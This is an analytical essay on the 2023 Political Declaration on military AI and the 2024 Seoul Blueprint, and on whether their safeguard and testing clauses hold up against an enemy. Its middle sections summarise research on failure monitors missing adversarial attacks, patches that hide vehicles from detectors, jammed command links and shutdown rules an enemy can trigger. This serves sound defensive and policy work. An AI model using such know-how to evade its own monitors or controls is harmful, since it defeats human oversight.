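There is a straightforward case that the rewrite weakened the commitment. In February the two abilities were a minimum, to which states were to add "other appropriate safeguards". In November the negotiators merged that minimum into the general duty, so each government now chooses which safeguards to adopt and decides what is appropriate. Engineers could test whether a system had the two abilities, but they have no test for whether its safeguards are "appropriate".

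American descriptions of the Declaration changed too. Steene and Jenks quote one in which high-consequence systems must be "capable of being deactivated if they demonstrate unintended behavior". Nine days later, Vergun gave a very similar description for the Pentagon's news service but did not mention deactivation. He still described the guidelines as ensuring the ability to detect and avoid unintended behaviour, which is more than measure J supports.

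The main defence of the rewrite is that some systems have no useful off switch. Switching off the software that keeps an unstable aircraft in the air will crash it. A ship's missile-defence system that is making mistakes may still be the crew's best protection while missiles are arriving. When a payroll program develops a fault, the right response is usually to go back to last month's version. Read literally, the February guideline called for the ability to disengage or deactivate all of these systems, so a government that followed it would have had to build off switches that nobody should use.

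Detection can also be impractical, because no general method exists for building a system that recognises all the unintended consequences of its actions, let alone avoids them. Steene and Jenks defend the word "minimize" in the measure on bias because they consider eliminating bias completely "an unattainable standard", and the negotiators may have had the same worry about detection. The new verb, "implement", also helps states that buy their AI abroad. Iceland, which has no standing army, and Malawi are unlikely to "design and engineer" much military AI, but they can implement safeguards for what they buy or use.

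The claim that the rewrite widened coverage is weaker. The February guidelines already applied to all military AI, and the word "serious" limited only the "other appropriate safeguards", not the two abilities. Deleting it extended the general duty to minor failures, but the practical gain is small because proportionality means that minor failures need only light safeguards. The negotiators could also have accommodated states that buy systems without changing the two abilities. They could have used the wording they kept in measure H, under which states "ensure" that systems have certain properties, whoever builds them.

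NATO's 2021 artificial intelligence strategy shows that a middle course was available. Under its principle of governability, AI applications "will allow for" two abilities: detecting and avoiding unintended consequences, and taking steps, "such as disengagement or deactivation", when a system shows unintended behaviour. The allies required both abilities and left only the kind of response flexible, which is enough to deal with the unstable aircraft and the payroll program. The negotiators of the November text adopted a very similar phrase about responses, but they also put "such as" before both abilities, which made the abilities themselves examples rather than requirements.

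On balance, the rewrite weakened the standard. There is a good engineering reason for the flexibility about switching off, but the reason for demoting detection is less convincing, because a state could have met a requirement to detect failures with different methods for different systems, including a human observer. The 29 NATO members among the endorsing states still had their firmer commitment from the alliance's strategy. For most of the other 17, measure J was probably the most specific international statement on AI safeguards they had accepted, and it did not commit them to any particular safeguard.

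### Whether an enemy can cause "unintended behavior"

The November text defines artificial intelligence and autonomy but not "failure" or "unintended behavior". The ordinary meaning of these terms supports a broad reading. Behaviour is unintended if the people responsible for the system did not intend it, whatever the cause. A reconnaissance drone that labels a missile launcher as a lorry is failing, whether because of fog or because the launcher's crew attached patterned panels.

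The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons supports the same conclusion, because its definition of failure includes enemy action as a cause. This support is limited, since the definition applies only within that directive and the negotiators did not adopt it.

Some of the context favours a narrower reading. The Declaration's opening paragraph states the aim to "minimize unintended bias and accidents" and does not mention attacks. Steene and Jenks note that unintended consequences may result from lawful conduct, which suggests that they had a state's own mistakes in mind. NATO's strategy discusses hostile interference in a separate passage and connects it with the principle of reliability, which covers testing, rather than governability, which covers disengagement.

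Behaviour caused by an enemy counts as "unintended behavior" under measure J, because none of this is strong enough to exclude it. An aim of reducing accidents does not rule out a duty to respond to other failures. It would also be odd if a state had to disengage a drone that was attacking the wrong target because of a software error, but not one that was doing so because an enemy had fooled it.

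This has only a modest effect, because measure J still lets the state choose the safeguard. A government could fit an alarm that detects camera faults well but deception poorly, and call it appropriate. Some attacks may also produce no unintended behaviour in the narrow sense. If an enemy jams a drone's radio link and the drone turns for home, it is doing what its designers intended, even though the enemy has ended its mission. If the enemy sends false satellite signals, the navigation software may follow its instructions correctly and still take the drone to the wrong place. Measure J also contains the phrase "unintended consequences", which fits that case better.

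### What "security" covers in measure I

Protection against attack fits more naturally under Measure I. Engineers generally use "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against people who mean harm. Since the negotiators listed both, "security" should add something to "safety", most obviously protection against deliberate interference.

In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board recommended testing the "safety, security, and robustness" of the Pentagon's AI (ANSI, *Defense Innovation Board Report on AI Features Ethics Principles, Recommendations*, 2019). The Pentagon replaced "robustness" with "effectiveness" when it adopted its principles the following year, but NATO used "robustness" in 2021. The United States and its allies thus had both versions available in 2023, and they kept "effectiveness" in the November text, which does not contain the word "robustness".

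NATO's strategy is nevertheless the best evidence that "security" covers adversarial manipulation. The allies recognised that others would probably try to exploit weaknesses in their AI, and wrote that they must strive to protect it from "interference, manipulation, or sabotage", in line with the reliability principle, whose sentence on testing closely resembles measure I. They also called for security certification, with threat analysis and audits to stress the systems. Well over half of the states that endorsed the Declaration in November 2023 belonged to NATO, which already linked AI testing with protection against attack.

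A sceptic could reply that NATO connected manipulation with the whole principle, including "robustness", a word the Declaration lacks. "Security" alone could then mean conventional computer security, such as passwords, encryption and keeping intruders out of the network. That would cover a saboteur who breaks into a contractor's computers and alters the training data, but not obviously a crew that paints its vehicles to fool a camera. The crew never accesses the system, and testing passwords would not reveal the weakness.

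"Effectiveness" fills much of that gap. A missile seeker is used to find targets whose crews are trying to hide, so a test against stationary, undisguised vehicles shows little about whether it is effective in that use. For any system whose defined use involves an enemy, measure I therefore calls for testing against at least the countermeasures an enemy is likely to try, even if "security" is read narrowly. This argument does not apply to software whose defined use involves no enemy, such as a program that schedules repairs. Whether measure I calls for such testing of that software depends on how broadly a state reads "security".

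Read as a whole, measure I covers adversarial manipulation. But it doesn't list attacks to test against or require a separate team to simulate the enemy, so a ministry could treat a brief trial against a few crude decoys as sufficient. A ministry could also interpret "security" in its conventional sense and define the system's use without an enemy, then skip adversarial testing altogether and still claim to have followed the measure.

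## Would the safeguards work against an opponent?

The two abilities that measure J gives as examples, detecting a failure and responding to it, depend on each other, since an off switch is of little use if nobody knows there is a fault, and an alarm is of little use if nobody can act on it. To stop a failing system, four things have to happen in order:

1. A detector or a person notices the fault.
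2. A person or an onboard rule decides what to do about it.
3. The decision takes effect, through a command sent over a link or a mechanism on the machine itself.
4. The system reaches a safe state, meaning a condition in which it can do little further harm.

Suppose ice covers the camera of a reconnaissance drone. An alarm appears on the operator's screen, the operator orders the drone home, the radio carries the order, and the drone lands at its base. If each of these four steps independently works 95% of the time, the whole chain works about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). Engineers can make the chain more reliable against accidents by improving whichever step fails most often. But an opponent can choose which step to attack, and the chain fails if any one of them is broken.

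### Detectors built for accidents

Most automatic detectors raise an alarm when a system's inputs or internal signals fall outside limits that engineers set from measurements of the system working properly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a common version, which checks that new inputs are "sufficiently similar" to the training data. Accidental faults often push values well outside the limits, but an opponent can look for an input that produces a wrong answer while keeping every value within them.

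In *TERMon*, Sateesan and Dushku (2026) measured how large the difference can be. They built a small hardware monitor for an image-recognition model. The monitor tracks eight numbers, including the image's average pixel value and the model's confidence in its answer. They set its limits so that it would wrongly flag about 1% of ordinary images. They then damaged the model by changing random bits in its stored weights. Separately, they used two standard attack methods to alter images to deceive an undamaged model. Each method changed the model's answer on more than 3,200 of 4,000 images, and they counted how many of those successful attacks the monitor flagged.

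| What the monitor faced | Share of images flagged |
|---|---|
| Healthy model, ordinary images (false alarms) | 1.03% |
| Model with harmful damage (ten cases) | 88.1% on average, 66.5% at worst |
| Healthy model, severe loss of contrast | 76.2% |
| Healthy model, severe fog | 15.3% |
| Healthy model, severe snow | 4.1% |
| Healthy model, successful attacks by one method | 16.1% |
| Healthy model, successful attacks by the other method | 1.3% |

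The monitor was good at finding a damaged model but nearly useless against one of the attacks, which it flagged about as often as ordinary images. It also missed most of the images with snow, so even some accidental conditions get past a detector of this kind. Damage also persists, which helps the defender because the monitor has repeated chances to detect it, whereas it has only one chance to detect a deception that lasts for a single image. Sateesan and Dushku calculate that an alarm requiring two flags in three consecutive images would have at least a 99% chance of catching even the least conspicuous harmful damage within twelve images.

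These figures come from one small model tested on tiny civilian photographs, and a richer monitor might do better. But the simulated attacker was fairly easy to defend against, because it had full knowledge of the model but none of the monitor. Sateesan and Dushku do not claim that their monitor resists attack, and they note that attackers who know a detector's rule have repeatedly evaded it.

### Jammed commands and missing safe states

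Once an alarm sounds, a human operator can weigh it against things the monitor does not measure, such as a report from another unit. That takes time and a working radio link. An enemy who jams the link may stop the alarm from reaching the operator or the operator's command from reaching the drone.

Some systems are designed to work without a communications link. *Nova 2, Legion-X, and the AI Political Declaration*, from West Point's Lieber Institute, describes a drone called Nova 2 that can map tunnels and multi-storey buildings without satellite navigation, communications or a pilot. If a drone like that malfunctions deep in a tunnel, a stop button on the operator's console won't stop it. It needs an onboard rule, which somebody has to write before the mission without knowing what the drone will encounter.

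The rule also works only if the system has a safe state to enter. A wheeled robot can usually just stop, but a munition in flight will come down somewhere even if its guidance switches off. Its designers could have it destroy itself, dive into open ground or carry on to its original aim point, but any of these may be the worst choice, depending on what is underneath. Self-destruction over the sea may harm nobody, while over a town it scatters debris. Whether a safe state exists therefore depends on the place and time as much as on the machine, and an opponent who can cause a failure may be able to cause it when there is no safe state. A government could give such a munition every ability that measure J mentions and still have no good way of using them.

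### Shutdown as a weapon

An enemy who learns what makes a system shut down has an easy way to disable it, so shutting down at the first sign of trouble may not be the cautious choice for a government. If an air-defence battery stops firing whenever its monitor detects unusual radar returns, the enemy can create such returns, wait for the battery to stand down, and then attack, without having to fool the battery about which objects are missiles. A drone that flies home whenever it loses its link has the same weakness.

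Engineers of civilian systems face a milder form of this problem. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) holds that a good monitor should make a system safer without making it less available, and counts needless interventions as a drawback. A monitor that checks ten images a second and wrongly flags 1% of them produces about six false flags a minute.

One remedy is to wait for more evidence before acting. Sateesan and Dushku calculate that if their system's alarm required four flags in six consecutive images, a healthy model would cause one false alarm in about 9.2 million images, assuming that the flags are independent. At ten images a second, false alarms would average more than ten days apart. But the chance of catching the least conspicuous damage within twelve images would fall to 93.6%, and the alarm would also miss any deception that ended before causing four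 flags.

A better remedy may be to base the response on predicted danger. Lin and Dutta (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, point out that unusual inputs do not necessarily lead to unsafe outcomes. Their monitor predicts a vehicle's path and checks whether that path would break a safety rule, such as a rule against hitting an obstacle. They tested it on racing-car collisions, with no enemy present. In a war, an opponent would find it harder to trigger such a monitor with inputs that are merely unusual, but could still try to corrupt the data the monitor uses to predict the path.

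### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose an armed force uses a recognition system 1,000 times, and accidental faults occur in 10 of those uses. A monitor catches 99% of such faults. The expected number that it misses is:

10 × (1 − 0.99) = 0.1

The force would have to use the system about 10,000 times to miss one fault on average, and most ministries would probably call that an appropriate safeguard. Now suppose that an opponent also attacks 100 of the 1,000 uses, and that half of the attacks pass the monitor:

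100 × 0.5 = 50

The same monitor, with the same excellent record on accidents, leaves 500 times as many attacks unnoticed as accidental faults.

The result does not depend much on the opponent attacking so often. If half of all attacks go unnoticed, one attack in every 5,000 uses is enough to cause as many misses as accidental faults do. Assuming that half go unnoticed is not especially pessimistic. At the rates Sateesan and Dushku found for single images, the monitor would miss about one of the 10 accidental faults and between 84 and 99 of 100 successful attacks. However, not every unnoticed attack leads to a disaster. For example, a patrol aircraft that overlooks a disguised boat may find it on the next pass.

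Measure I calls for testing within a system's "well-defined uses". Testers can estimate the accident figure this way, because accidents come from conditions that the definition describes, such as daylight, rain and worn cameras. They can reproduce those conditions, count the faults, and add artificial faults if there are too few to measure the monitor reliably. They cannot sample attacks in advance in the same way, because an opponent will later choose how often to attack and keep whichever method passes the monitor most often. If the defined use leaves out the enemy, the trial will contain no attacks, and its report will give the accident figure of 0.1 but omit the attack figure of 50.

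### What ordinary trials miss

Experiments on recognising vehicles from the air show the same gap. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of a detector that finds cars in aerial images: one with no special protection, one retrained in the ordinary way on local images, and one trained to resist attack. In one experiment they placed printed-style patches on the cars in 541 images from a drone flying over a crowded car park. Some patches had random patterns and others had patterns designed to hide the car. The table gives each detector's average confidence in registering the cars, from 0 to 1. The usual threshold for reporting a car is 0.50.

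| Detector | No patch | Random pattern | Pattern designed against the unprotected detector | Pattern designed against the detector under test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Ordinary retraining | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Trained to resist attack | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

A tester who tried only clean images and random patches would conclude that ordinary retraining had produced the best detector and that the patches hardly reduced its performance. Designed patterns reverse the ranking. The images show civilian cars, so the exact numbers would not carry over to tanks, but a military tester could make the same mistake.

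Trials can mislead even when no enemy interferes. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, tested a general-purpose model on pictures of 18 types of military vehicle, including the T-72 and the Leopard 2. Retraining only the model's final stage on a few examples of each type raised its accuracy on clear pictures from 55.6% to 88.0%. The researchers also covered between none and all of each picture with artificial snow, in steps of 5%. On average, the model kept 54.0% of its clear-picture accuracy before the retraining and 36.0% after it.

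Multiplying each share by the accuracy on clear pictures gives an accuracy, averaged across the range of snow, of about 30% before the retraining and 32% after, a gain of about two points compared with 32 points on clear pictures. Retraining the whole model kept more of the robustness (44.5%), though less than the original had. Van Woerden and colleagues ran each evaluation only once, so small differences mean little, but a defence ministry that accepted the retrained model because of its 88% accuracy on clear pictures would have a poor idea of how it performs in winter.

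### Drones under jamming

Similar problems with radio links have appeared in field trials. In June 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, spent four days in Alaska testing long-range attack drones while trying to jam their signals. Defense News' *Jammed and confused Alaska trial shows pitfalls of fielding US drones* (2025) reported that two companies took part and that neither drone performed well under electronic attack. One repeatedly failed to find its target when jammed and finally crashed into a hill. The other flew past its target, hit the ground and caught fire. Both improved by the end of the trial, and Trent Emeneker, the official in charge, warned that it was too early to separate the effects of jamming from software bugs. This small test of prototypes cannot show how American drones perform in general, but it does show how a drone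 can fail when it has no safe state to fall back on. The crashes did little harm on an empty range.

In the first round of the Pentagon's larger competition for cheap attack drones, in February 2026, drones flew to stationary targets up to 10 kilometres away "in a non-jamming environment", according to Defense Daily's *Drone Dominance Program Round Two Likely To Include More Complex Missions*. The winning drone scored 99.3, but the score did not measure how well it would cope with jamming. Radio jammers cannot block its commands, however, because they travel through a fibre-optic cable. For the second round, organisers planned continuous jamming, moving targets and missions by day and night, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Program Qualifies 48 Companies For Gauntlet 2 Trials*. Most of the drones have human pilots, but the scoring also rewards automatic target recognition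 and guidance in the last part of the flight.

Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, reported that the department planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the best performers. Terrill (2026), in *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition*, named the two companies with the highest scores. A purchase that large gives manufacturers a strong reason to prepare for jamming. But hitting a target and stopping on command are different abilities, and a drone that is good at continuing its mission without a link may be harder to call off. A buyer who cares about deactivation has to test it separately, under the same jamming.

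### What layers of protection can achieve

Defenders of flexible safeguards have a good answer to much of this criticism. A sensible armed force does not rely on a single monitor. It can combine several kinds of protection, test them against people trying to defeat them, and restrict when and where the system operates.

The evidence supports each part of that reply to some degree. Better training clearly helps. Wang and colleagues ran a second experiment with 843 images from a fixed camera above a street. A pattern designed against the detector cut the confidence of the ordinarily retrained version from 0.96 to 0.14, but it cut the confidence of the version trained to resist attack only from 0.92 to 0.62. They also printed patches with a pattern designed without knowledge of the defence and fixed them to car roofs. The version trained to resist attack detected the cars with an average confidence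 of 0.75, compared with 0.38 after ordinary retraining and 0.01 with no protection.

The protection had limits. When Wang and colleagues varied their attack in five ways, the most successful variant lowered the protected detector's confidence to 0.48, just below the usual threshold. In blurred images without a patch, the protected detector's confidence was 0.65, while the ordinarily retrained one kept 0.95. Protection can also require more computing power, which matters on a small drone. *ARMOR* (2026), an unrelated paper of the same name on recognising targets in radar images, notes that adversarial training often needs larger models, which take more computation to run.

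A second layer can check the first from outside. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) presents a method for predicting when a detector has missed a person. It uses a separate general-purpose model, so it can flag failures even when the detector's own signals look normal. In the worked example, a second check that caught half of the 50 unnoticed attacks would leave 25. But this assumes that an attack that passes one check is no more likely than any other to pass the next. In the car-park experiment, a pattern designed against the unprotected detector also cut the retrained detector's confidence from 0.94 to 0.55. Related models can therefore share a weakness, and layers work best when they fail for different reasons.

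Limits on time and place have the advantage that nobody needs to recognise a deception for them to work. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reported on a Swedish drone that chose its own target but relied on a map drawn by a human. If a map confines a drone to an area with no civilians, even a successful deception can do less harm. If such limits kept the system away from 60 of the 100 attacks in the worked example, then together with the second check they would reduce the unnoticed attacks to 10. A limit on place requires the drone to locate itself correctly, which false satellite signals can prevent. A limit on time needs only an onboard clock, so it is harder to defeat from outside.

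Testing against a capable opponent is also practical. The Ukrainian company Phantom Defense built the counter-drone environment for the second round of the Pentagon's competition. Mukhina (2026) reported in *Ukrainian producer that neutralized more than 7,000 drones over 100 square kilometers* that the Pentagon then invited the company to continue. People who have spent a year bringing down real drones are likely to find weaknesses that a manufacturer's own engineers would miss.

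Even so, testers can cover only part of what might happen in a war. Suitable sites are hard to find. C4ISRNet's *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (2025) reported that Emeneker had started looking for one the summer before the Alaska trial, with Ukraine at the top of his list. The Pentagon's independent testing office, DOT&E, concedes in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that live testing across all combat scenarios "is simply not feasible". It wants to fill the gaps with simulations that testers keep checking against physical trials, and acknowledges that it cannot adequately confirm resilience against emerging threats because its facilities fall short. The United States spends more on military testing than most endorsing states could afford, so smaller armed forces will probably have larger gaps.

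The reply is therefore a good argument that armed forces can greatly reduce the risk. It is a weaker defence of measure J, because the measure does not include layered safeguards, hostile testing or limits on time and place.

### What a clause would have to say

A clause that covered these cases would need to name the opponent, apply to the safeguards as well as the system, and deal with the moment when the link or the safe state is missing. One possible wording is:

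> States should ensure that military AI capabilities and their safeguards withstand deliberate interference with data, models, sensors and communications, to a degree proportionate to the consequences of failure. Before use and after significant changes, they should test both against opponents who know how the safeguards work and adapt to them. For each use, States should define how the system will respond to a detected failure or a lost link, and what safe state it will reach. Where no safe state exists, they should limit when and where the system is used. They should also test whether an opponent could trigger the system's response on purpose.

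None of this would be new to specialists. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of radar target recognition, lists "adversarial perturbations or electronic jamming" among the things a robust system must withstand. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons also requires testing against adversaries who adapt. The wording also does not require an off switch for every system, and avoiding that requirement was the best reason for the flexibility that negotiators introduced in November 2023. An unstable aircraft could comply by handing control to simpler software, and a munition could comply through limits on where its owner launches it.

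The phrase about opponents who know how the safeguards work is there to stop a ministry from passing its own test by choosing a weak opponent. In the street experiment, the protected detector's confidence was 0.73 against a pattern designed without knowledge of the defence, 0.62 against one designed with that knowledge, and 0.48 after further attempts. Only the last figure is below the threshold at which the detector would normally report a car.

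## 2024: the Declaration's working groups and the Seoul Blueprint for Action

Under the November text, each endorsing state could decide which safeguards were appropriate. The endorsing states had also committed to keep talking, and to "refine these measures or establish additional measures" where they saw fit. Steene and Jenks described the Declaration as the "beginning of a process". That process might have supplied what measure J lacked. It started in March 2024 with a meeting near Washington. Six months later, a larger group of governments agreed on the second REAIM text in Seoul.

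### The first plenary

The United States held the first plenary meeting of endorsing states on 19 and 20 March 2024 at the University of Maryland. The meeting drew 161 representatives from 60 countries, some of them online, according to *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI in the Military* (2024), an account by CISSM, the university research centre that co-hosted it. Forty-six of the countries had endorsed the Declaration and 14 were observers, according to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push*. The Declaration had 54 endorsing states in all, including one that joined during the plenary, so eight did not attend.

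Ukraine had not endorsed the Declaration in November 2023, but an earlier Breaking Defense report lists it among the endorsing states just before the plenary. Ukraine, South Korea and the Netherlands each briefed the meeting on their own policies. Few delegations are likely to have known more than Ukraine's about how drones fail under enemy interference. Madeline Mortelmans, the Pentagon's acting assistant secretary for strategy, said afterwards that Ukraine had "unique experience" of AI and autonomy in war.

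Neither public account of the meeting mentions jamming or deception, though delegates may well have discussed them in the closed sessions. The dangers described are all accidents. CISSM reports that unintended bias was a recurring theme, and gives the example of a system that mistakes noncombatants for fighters because of skewed data. Mallory Stewart, the State Department official who opened the conference, illustrated the need for well-defined uses with the example of lawyers who had used ChatGPT to write briefs and ended up citing invented cases.

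### Three working groups

The endorsing states set up three working groups to operate until a second plenary the following year. The groups' subjects, as Breaking Defense describes them, match the lettered measures of the November text as follows.

| Working group | Led by | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | United States and Bahrain | H (well-defined uses), I (testing), J (safeguards) |
| Accountability | Canada and Portugal | E (appropriate care), F (auditable methods and documentation), G (training) |
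| Oversight | Austria | B (legal reviews), C (senior officials), D (unintended bias) |

The assurance group was responsible for nearly everything related to robustness. Mortelmans explained that the United States had picked these technical subjects because it had a "particular comparative advantage" in them. That was reasonable, since the Pentagon already had detailed rules for testing weapons against enemy countermeasures.

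Descriptions of the group's work implied stricter requirements than the text it was supposed to implement. Breaking Defense wrote that the safeguards would include "a kill switch" if need be, and Bruun and colleagues, in their survey of 2024 for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), wrote of "human override capabilities". Measure J mentions disengaging or deactivating a system only as an example of a response, but a reader of either description could easily conclude that the endorsing states had promised an off switch.

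According to Bruun and colleagues, the working groups were to promote the Declaration through technical exchanges, shared best practices and the development of technical standards. Standards would have been the most valuable of these. If the assurance group had agreed that anyone testing a failure detector must include attackers who know how it works, and must record how many of their attacks it misses, engineers would have had a specific test to run. Governments would not have had to renegotiate the Declaration.

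Before the plenary, a State Department official told Breaking Defense that smaller groups of states could hold exchanges, workshops and wargames, then report to an annual plenary that would agree on the lessons and set the next year's agenda. A wargame would suit measure J particularly well because one side tries to beat the other. A team playing the enemy could try to jam a drone's link or trigger its shutdown rule to show its owner whether the safeguard helped.

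### The Responsible AI Toolkit

The American delegation presented the Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit as an example. The Chief Digital and AI Office had published this online resource in November 2023 to help officials apply the department's ethical principles in practice. Matthew Kuan Johnson, the toolkit's chief architect, walked the delegates through it and took questions, in a presentation that Stewart called "amazing".

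Johnson said a few days later that allied governments had welcomed the American effort to share such material openly. He said the next task was to move from high-level principles to tests, benchmarks and metrics, "so you can actually demonstrate how you are following the principles". Such a demonstration would go well beyond measure J, which lets a ministry simply declare its safeguards appropriate. But Johnson was describing an ambition, and he did not specify who would see the demonstration.

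A free toolkit is attractive to a small defence ministry because borrowing another country's procedures is cheaper than developing its own. The State Department official hoped that less wealthy countries could "get ahead of the issue" before they invested in military AI. Mortelmans stressed that the United States was not imposing its standards on anyone, so governments could adopt part of the toolkit or ignore it. A ministry that adopted the toolkit would not also be adopting the rules on adaptive adversaries and spoofing in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09.

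### Why the meetings were closed

American officials saw privacy as an advantage of the Declaration over other forums. Stewart contrasted the Declaration with the United Nations, where every country discusses every subject, and with REAIM, where campaigners and companies take part. She told Breaking Defense that the Declaration offered "an environment in which governments can discuss the challenges that they're experiencing".

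There is a good security argument for this confidentiality. A government that discloses how its drone behaves after losing its radio link tells enemies what jamming will achieve. Officers are also more likely to admit that a monitor failed its trials when no journalists are present. But a meeting of 60 delegations, 14 of them from states that had not endorsed the Declaration, is a poor place to share secrets, so any very frank exchange would have had to happen in the smaller groups.

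Organising the plenary may have done some good in itself. The State Department official pointed out that each government had to work out whom to send and which of its agencies dealt with the subject. That would be a modest improvement in a country where nobody had been responsible for military AI. Outsiders could see little beyond that. The endorsing states had undertaken to "release appropriate information" about how they were implementing the measures, but the commitment had no deadline or format, and the closed meetings set neither.

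### What the groups produced

None of the three groups appears to have published a report, a standard or minutes. The nearest thing to a public account is a 72-minute recording of a side event at the United Nations, which Bruun and colleagues date to 29 October 2024. According to its description on UN Web TV, the event would show how endorsing states are "putting principles into action". The description mentions expert-level exchanges and capacity-building, but no document or result. Bruun and colleagues cite the recording for what the groups were meant to do, and report no output from them. The SIPRI researchers' review of military AI policy in 2025 mentions the Declaration only in a list of initiatives taken from a UN report.

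The groups may have been active despite this silence. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, refer to "capacity-building work previously done" under the Declaration and suggest that REAIM could take over some of it. The groups also had little time to get dozens of governments to agree on a technical standard. They had existed for about ten months when a new American administration took office in January 2025, after which the process stopped, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*.

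By the end of 2024, 58 states had endorsed the Declaration, four more than at the plenary. As far as outsiders could tell, these states had not defined "appropriate safeguards" any more precisely than they had a year earlier.

### The Seoul summit and its safeguard clause

South Korea held the second REAIM summit in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024, with Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as co-hosts. The summit had 47 breakout sessions, and in one special session technical experts discussed engineering approaches to responsible use. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that the previous summit had been about shared understanding and "now we are getting more towards action".

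The resulting Blueprint has 20 numbered paragraphs in three parts, on international security, implementation and future governance. In paragraph 9(d), its safeguard clause, the states acknowledge that appropriate safeguards are needed to ensure the "reliability and trustworthiness" of AI applications and "to reduce the risks of malfunctions or unintended consequences". This is an advance on the Call to Action from The Hague, in which the states stressed the importance of safeguards without saying what they were for.

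Paragraph 9(d) lists only "data, algorithmic and other biases" as causes. "Malfunction" is also narrower than "failure", the word used in measure J. An engineer would call a frozen camera a malfunction, but many engineers would hesitate to use the word if a patterned panel made a model label a missile launcher as a lorry while the camera and model were both working normally. "Unintended consequences" is broad enough to cover that error, as it was in the Declaration, but a ministry reading the whole sentence would probably think of faulty data and code.

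Paragraph 10 lists measures including rigorous testing and evaluation, continuous monitoring, "enhanced cyber security", and verification, validation and accreditation (an official decision that a system is acceptable for a particular use). But the states commit only to "engaging in further discussions" and "promoting dialogue" on developing such measures, so a government could keep the commitment by taking part in such talks, even if it never tested anything.

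In paragraph 11 the states encourage confidence-building and risk-reduction measures and the exchange of good practices and lessons learned. They also mention publishing case studies, though no government has to write one. Other armed forces would learn more from a frank case study of a drone that crashed under jamming, including which safeguard failed, than from another statement of principles.

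Lee reported in *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out* that Brekelmans said the Blueprint laid out what kind of risk assessments states should make. The text is less specific than that: the preamble says risks "need to be identified, assessed and addressed", but none of the 20 paragraphs describes an assessment.

### Malicious use, electronic warfare and the missing enemy

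The Blueprint's references to hostile actors do not cover attacks on military AI. In paragraph 3 the states recognise a risk of "misuse or malicious use of the technology", which concerns people who use AI to do harm, such as a terrorist group with a targeting program, rather than people who interfere with somebody else's AI. Paragraph 4 lists electronic warfare among the uses of AI by armed forces that deserve attention. This includes a jammer that uses machine learning to pick its frequencies, but not a drone that loses its link because of that jammer.

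The word "robust" occurs twice. In paragraph 6 it describes controls to stop "irresponsible actors" from acquiring military AI, and in paragraph 10 it describes national oversight. Neither use refers to how well a system resists attack. The controls in paragraph 6 also help with that, however, because it is harder for an enemy to design inputs that fool a model without having the model.

"Enhanced cyber security" comes closest to protecting a state's own systems. But it is only one of the subjects for further discussion, and like a narrow reading of "security" in measure I, it leaves out painted vehicles and false satellite signals. The Blueprint is a little weaker than the Call on data. In The Hague, the states called for mechanisms to govern data quality, explicitly including training data. In paragraph 17 of the Blueprint, they acknowledge a need for more discussion of data governance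 and mention collection, storage and deletion, but not quality or training.

No paragraph mentions switching off or disengaging a system. For weapons, paragraph 9(e) can fairly be read as implying this ability, since it refers to "human judgement and control over the use of force" and an officer who cannot call off an attack has little control over it. That reading does not cover the many systems that use no force, such as reconnaissance drones and intelligence software, or settle what happens when an enemy has cut the officer's link to the weapon.

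### The verbs compared

The texts overlap in subject but differ a good deal in what an endorsing state puts its name to.

| Subject | November text | Blueprint |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | States "should ensure" that systems undergo appropriate and rigorous testing | "Commit to engaging in further discussions" on measures that include testing |
| Safeguards | States "should implement" them, with detection and response as examples | "Acknowledge" that reliability needs them |
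| Systems that keep learning | States "should ensure" that critical safety features have not degraded | No separate provision; continuous monitoring is a subject for discussion |
| Switching off | One example of a response | No provision |
| Information about implementation | Endorsing states "will" release what is appropriate | "Encourage" exchange of good practices |
| Putting the measures into effect | Endorsing states "will" implement them | No equivalent |

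Only three of the Blueprint's 20 paragraphs begin with "Commit", and the commitments are to further discussions, cooperation on capacity-building, and continuing dialogue. The other 17 begin with verbs such as "recognize", "stress" and "acknowledge". "Must" occurs twice, both times about complying with law that already binds states, so the firm wording adds no new burden.

The Declaration's measures H, I and J still applied to states that had endorsed both texts, because in paragraph 19 the Blueprint's supporters acknowledge the Declaration along with other initiatives and call for all of them to be "complementary". But a state that had endorsed only the Blueprint had not accepted even the flexible standard in measure J.

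### Who supported it, and why China did not

South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported that 61 of the more than 90 governments at the ministerial meeting supported the Blueprint. Bruun and colleagues later counted 63 supporters, perhaps because two more had joined. Ukraine supported it, while India and Israel attended but did not. The Japan Times (2024) listed Russia among the participants that refused, but Bruun and colleagues state that the organisers had not invited Russia, because of the war in Ukraine.

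China's refusal attracted the most attention because China had endorsed the Call the year before. Just Security attributed the refusal mainly to the nuclear language in paragraph 5. Fortune (2024) opened its story on the summit with the same passage. The paragraph calls for human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. It adds that this is "without prejudice" to the goal of abolishing nuclear weapons, which addresses the objection that led to the removal of a similar passage from the Declaration.

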